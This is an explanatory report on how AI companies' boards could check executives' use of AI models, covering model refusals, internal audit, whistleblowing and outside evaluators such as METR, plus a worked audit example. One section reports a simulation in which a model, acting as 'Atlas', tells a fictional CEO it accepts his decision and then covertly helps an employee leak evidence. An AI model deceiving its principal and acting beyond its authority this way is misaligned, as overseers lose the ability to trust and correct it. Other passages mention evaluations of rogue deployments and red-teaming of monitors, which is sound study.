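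Even a control that the founder can waive may be useful if the founder has to disclose each waiver. Bankman-Fried raised more than $1.8 billion from investors who believed that FTX had proper controls, according to the SEC. If he had been required to tell them about Alameda's exemption, he could still have granted it, but many of them would probably not have invested. At a company whose founder controls the board, a reliable rule about disclosing waivers might do more good than another layer of approval.

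### When the model refuses

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse improper requests from executives. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert secret loyalties. Unlike an employee, a model does not risk losing a salary if it refuses the chief executive.

Anthropic has published a similar rule in its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the version published in January 2026 covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, not every specialised one. Refusals therefore work only if the company also restricts access to helpful-only models.

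A model may also fail to recognise an improper request. If an executive asks for a summary of how each director has voted, the model can't easily tell whether the executive is preparing for a meeting or planning to remove someone. Forethought therefore recommends that companies also review patterns of use over time, taking each user's role and duties into account.

A simulation reported in July 2026 shows a different problem, in which a model did much more than refuse. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the role of "Atlas", an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Atlas had access to staff messages, calendars and research files, and instructions to be helpful and honest and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

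The researchers led Atlas to find conflicting results in a safety test of a model the company planned to release. Atlas told the team, then emailed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas told him it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to raise the concern outside the company, and helped her leak it.

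None of this happened at the real Anthropic, and the test is weak evidence of how often Claude would behave this way. The researchers designed the scenario to look like a cover-up, and the instruction to do the right thing may have encouraged Atlas to act. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. He added that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI as dangerous.

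The simulation is also only indirectly relevant to an executive's secret use of a model. The fictional Amodei made a product decision that a chief executive might well have the authority to make, and he didn't ask Atlas to do anything for his personal benefit. The test therefore doesn't show whether Claude would refuse to spy on a director for him, though it does show that a model can tell a chief executive it accepts an order and then work against that order, even without a secret loyalty to anyone.

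Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, considered this "AI out of control" even if Claude's motives were ethical. He asked who could be sure that a future model would always act on ethical motives, and who was accountable for a leak that nobody had told Claude to arrange. Anthropic also called Claude's behaviour misaligned and said it needed mitigation. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now because the company does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough.

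Forethought, by contrast, wants developers to configure AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. This is compatible with Lynch's concern if humans decide in advance whom the model may alert and about what. Atlas chose whom to tell. A company could instead let a model report suspicious requests only to the board's safety committee. A leak can't be reversed, but the committee could close the matter if the alert was mistaken.

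The committee would have to receive these reports directly, because executives could otherwise intercept them. It should also expect false alarms and not treat a report as proof of misconduct. An executive who disagreed with the model could explain the request to the directors, who could approve it if the explanation convinced them. The model could therefore delay the executive, but the directors would make the final decision.

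## Who could audit the executives

Logs and access controls restrain a chief executive only if somebody checks them and reports the findings to the directors. To judge who could do this, it helps to ask who appoints the checker, who can dismiss them, what they may see, whom they report to, and whether executives can edit the result. A weakness on any one of these points can make an audit ineffective. For example, an auditor who can read every log is of little use if the chief executive can end the contract before the report is due.

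| Candidate | Who appoints it | Who can dismiss it | What it may see | Whom it tells | Can executives edit the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit that answers to the board | The board's audit committee | The same committee | In principle, anything in the company | The committee | No, but they can reply |
| Employees | Managers | Managers, though the law protects some reports | Whatever their jobs show them | Managers, directors, the state or the press | They can ignore a warning that stops with them |
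| METR's pilot at four companies | METR and each company, by agreement | Any company could leave silently | Top internal models and some private information | Each company, then the public | They could remove non-public details |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Probably Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | The public | Only through narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Mainly OpenAI and the public | They can ask for redactions |
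| Illinois's required auditors, from 2028 | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably whatever the audit's scope requires | Probably the company first | Depends on the rules |
| A state examiner like those at banks | The state | The state | Whatever the law lets it demand | The state | No |

A state examiner would be best suited to audit executives, but none of the American state AI laws creates one. Among the people a board could appoint now, internal auditors are the best choice.

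### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they check. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have them, but Nasdaq does not. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such auditors could do at an AI company. It found little evidence that existing outside checks at these companies go beyond narrow technical questions to cover how the companies are run.

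The proposal divides audits into three levels. Model-level audits check whether safety tests reflect how a model behaves. System-level audits test access controls, logging and monitoring. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, what information they have, and who can override a control.

An audit of executives' access would need to combine the system and governance levels. Gomez and colleagues warn that a company's procedures can look sound on paper while its systems fail. They cite Equifax, the credit agency hacked in 2017, which had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had not patched the known weakness that the hackers used. An auditor therefore has to read the policy on executive access and then check the accounts themselves.

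This is the cheaper kind of audit. Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most expensive because they need scarce AI specialists, whereas ordinary IT auditors already know how to test access controls and logs. A board can therefore have a few dozen accounts checked without waiting for a new profession to develop.

The company could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent, but using one exposes more of the company's secrets to outsiders, and the firm may hope to sell the company consulting work. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible choice is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This has a further advantage for auditing executives, because if the chief executive pressured the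 head of audit to drop a finding, a specialist with a career elsewhere would also know about it.

Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or the period after an incident, because formal audits take weeks and distract safety staff. But a review of executives' access is small, and auditors do most of the work. Software could also check daily for new exemptions from logging, which Gomez and colleagues would call continuous auditing.

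The head of audit normally proposes a yearly plan and the board approves it, so an executive could not quietly remove their own account from it. This protection is weaker where a founder controls the board. Internal auditors may struggle to stay independent at founder-led companies, according to earlier research cited by Gomez and colleagues.

### How internal auditors caught WorldCom's managers

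In June 2002, internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom exposed one of the largest accounting frauds in history. Managers had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs, mostly fees for using other companies' networks, as investments. This let WorldCom spread the costs over many years and report profits it had not made.

Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, was one of the people responsible for the fraud. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to him day to day but could also go to the board's audit committee. Her department had mostly worked on how efficiently the company operated and left its accounts to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had not caught the fraud.

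The Wall Street Journal later reported that Cooper's team customarily needed Sullivan's approval for full access to the accounting system. One of her auditors, Gene Morse, gained access anyway through a colleague in IT who was testing new software. He found huge entries that nobody could support with documents.

Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. Cooper instead went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee. Within two weeks of Sullivan's request, the board had dismissed Sullivan and announced the fraud. Investigators eventually put the false entries at about $11 billion. Sullivan and the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, both went to prison for fraud.

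The WorldCom case is good evidence that internal auditors can catch the people above them, but Cooper's team needed courage and some luck. If the IT department had refused Morse, Sullivan might have had months to hide the entries. An AI company's auditors should have standing permission to read the access records, so they never have to ask an executive for access.

Auditors looking for private use of a model would also have less evidence to find. WorldCom's fraud had to appear in the published accounts every quarter, and several accountants had helped make the entries. An executive's conversation with a model need not change any number the company publishes.

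### Employees who report

An administrator who creates an unlogged account for the chief executive may be the only other person who knows about it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees a way to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share reports with the directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

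Without that exception, a complaint about the chief executive would go to the chief executive. But the channel covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The administrator might not qualify, and most executives' assistants would not. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law, but secret use of a model may break only a company rule.

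Anonymity also gives little protection when few people know the secret. If only three employees knew about the account, the chief executive could guess who had talked. A board could protect them better by opening the channel to all staff, having an outside law firm run it, and requiring a director's approval before the company dismisses anyone who has used it.

Warnings that go only to management can stop there. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police in 2025 about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. The company's leaders decided against it, and the user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it had banned the account and that the activity had not met its standard of a credible and imminent risk. The leaders did consider the warning, but the employees had nobody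 independent to appeal to.

Going to the directors can be risky too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, said he had received a formal warning for sending directors a memo about the company's weak protection against spies. OpenAI said it had not fired him for raising concerns, and he himself described a dispute over a document he had shared with outside researchers.

In 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, apparently for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside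 evaluators.

The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to punish people who leak its secrets, even if they mean well. But Zvi points out that even a justified dismissal could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators. Nothing in these accounts suggests the three had accused an executive of using a model privately.

### METR's pilot at four companies

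Outside evaluators worry less about losing their jobs, but they need the company to give them access. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The companies also described how their staff used and monitored AI.

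METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then published one report on all four. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.

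If a company could quietly withdraw from an audit of its executives, the audit would fail, because companies with something to hide would be the most likely to withdraw. The audit agreement should therefore require an announcement if the audit ends early.

METR also acknowledged that it needs to stay on good terms with the companies. It challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader wrote in a comment on METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

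METR stands by its conclusions and does not depend on the companies for money. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR still depends on companies for access, which would matter more in an audit of executives. A company can forgive a report that its agents might misbehave, but a chief executive accused of misconduct might be the person deciding whether METR could come back.

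### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

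Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models remained off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company feared that design secrets could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but said it would generally try to share those secrets when a question required it. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

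METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so these terms may reflect hard bargaining.

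Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the programme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the programme the best news he had seen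 all week, because companies rarely volunteer for this kind of oversight.

Krell is probably right about the company as a whole, but his objection is much weaker for executives' access, which two people could review in a few weeks if Anthropic gave them the records. Excluding privileged information could be a bigger obstacle if an executive claimed privilege too freely.

### OpenAI's four assessors

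OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. It gave each of four groups a separate task:

| Assessor | Task | Length of first stage | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success | Not announced | A broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
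| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and finding the causes of bad behaviour | Not announced | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Critics quickly noted that this fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the same. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read Slack, where employees talk to each other, and that only two seemed able to interview staff. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

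OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and sets different terms for each group. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but the published terms support much of the criticism. For example, Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI says the purpose is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen outsiders before giving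 them access to its most valuable secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key was for public models and METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

The rules on talking to employees would most hinder an investigation of an executive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer therefore could not report the chief executive to Apollo in confidence.

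Apollo also cannot publish what an approved employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may decline to confirm, and Apollo may then say that it declined. If an engineer told Apollo about an executive's unlogged account, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can still withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. An outsider who has not seen the information would struggle to tell whether the stated reason is a pretext.

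Other companies should copy the way Transluce reports to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Under their agreement, OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but the committee receives the full version, and Transluce can take complaints about access directly to the committee. This gives directors facts that executives have not edited, including facts about internal-only models that Transluce cannot discuss in public.

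Short visits also limit what assessors can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often have limited time, access and information. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor reading executives' conversations should be especially careful about relying on the audited company's own model, because executives may be able to change its instructions.

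### Whether any agreement covers executives

No published agreement provides for an evaluator to examine executives' own use of models. Evaluators in these programmes look for models that deceive people, escape control or speed up AI research dangerously. Zvi complains that none of OpenAI's four assessments even checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this an evaluator's main job.

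METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to allowing an audit of executives because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. If METR found that an executive had an unlogged helpful-only model, it could probably publish this. But METR has access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams, which may be unable to see the chief executive's conversations. In October and November, METR published reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviews concerned misaligned models and automated research.

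Some of OpenAI's assessors might discover an executive's undisclosed use of a model by accident. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to examine, among other claims, whether models attempt subversion during internal deployment. An assessor checking this could read records of how people inside the company use the models, and might notice an odd conversation if those records included executives. However, Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, and a model that simply obeyed an executive would not count as subversive.

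Extending these agreements to cover executives would take little work. Apollo already tests a short list of specific claims, and a company could add the claim that no executive used an unlogged model that quarter. METR has also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents, and did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR reported new weaknesses both times. The same testers could check whether the monitoring still works when the user is the chief executive.

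AI safety researchers could confirm technical facts, such as whether a log is complete, and leave questions about conflicts of interest to lawyers and internal auditors. A company might object that the researchers have no training in investigating executives, but they would not need it for this technical work.

### Auditors and examiners that the law requires

Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. If a company's safety framework requires executives to use logged systems, an auditor checking the company against its framework should test whether they do. If the framework doesn't mention executives, the auditor may have no reason to check which systems they use. A board can make these audits more useful by adding the rule to the framework before the audits begin.

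Companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors, and Arthur Andersen's failure at WorldCom shows the danger of this arrangement. After that scandal and Enron's, Congress made the audit committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring a listed company's outside auditor. AI companies could voluntarily adopt the same rule for safety auditors.

State examiners would be independent of the company. New York has placed its new AI office in the department that examines the state's banks and insurers, so the office's staff could learn from colleagues who already examine companies. State examiners would still need clear legal authority to enter an AI company and read its logs, staff who could understand those logs, and strict rules to stop a governor or president from using the information against political opponents.

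For now, states mostly investigate after something goes wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would never show an evaluator, including executives' conversations with models if they are relevant. But the company must have kept those records, and a lawsuit comes too late to protect the board's next decision.

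### A review of one quarter

Suppose the head of internal audit at an AI company reviews executives' access to AI models from July to September 2026, with help from an outside security specialist. Company policy lets executives use unreleased models for company work on logged systems. Access to helpful-only models requires two approvals and an expiry date.

The auditor starts by listing people, because a list of declared accounts would miss the undeclared ones. The company has nine senior executives, and six assistants and chiefs of staff act on their behalf. The identity system shows 33 accounts belonging to these 15 people or to AI agents they started. The auditor then searches the gateway's records for accounts that used a restricted model and finds a 34th, called "demo-2", which has no named owner. An administrator explains that he created it so the chief executive could demonstrate a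 helpful-only model to a visiting minister.

Five of the 34 accounts could use a helpful-only model at some point in the quarter. Four had proper approvals that ended on time. The approval for demo-2 covered only 9 July, but the account still worked on 30 September, 83 days later.

Before reading any conversations, the auditor checks that the log is complete. The auditor finds that nobody exempted an executive from logging, older entries match the hash recorded in the board's minutes, and the servers processed about as much text as the log contains. The only gap is an afternoon in August when logging failed for the whole company.

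The 34 accounts made 11,400 requests in the quarter. Reading them all would take weeks and expose a lot of private information, so the auditor reads all 101 requests made through demo-2, 57 requests that software flagged for mentioning directors, staff investigations or shares in other companies, and a random sample of 200 from the rest.

The random sample is a weak test for rare misuse. If 1% of the remaining requests were improper, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one. If only ten were improper, the chance would be about 16%. The auditor therefore reads everything from the helpful-only model, where a single request could matter.

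Most of the flagged requests are harmless, such as one for a draft speech thanking a retiring director. Five are harder to explain. Somebody used demo-2 on two evenings in August to look for weaknesses in a small drug company's finances.

The auditor saves copies of the records, finds out from the administrator who had the password, and only then questions the chief executive. The chief executive says the company was thinking of buying the drug maker. The head of acquisitions produces a memo from July that supports this, and the chief executive's declared investments include no shares in the drug maker. The explanation is probably true, but the chief executive still used a shared account and a model approved for something else, on an acquisition the directors had not heard about.

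The auditor sends a two-page report to the audit committee and a copy to the chief executive on the same day. The chief executive can attach a reply but cannot change the text. The report gives the numbers of people, accounts and permissions, and describes demo-2 and the five requests. It also lists what the review could not test: spoken instructions to staff outside the 15, copies of the weights on other computers, undeclared investments, and conversations with other companies' models.

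The committee discusses the report without the chief executive in the room. It closes demo-2, bans accounts without owners, and asks for software that ends access automatically. It also asks the chief executive when the board was going to hear about the drug company, and tells the outside specialist to repeat the account search in November, without warning anyone.
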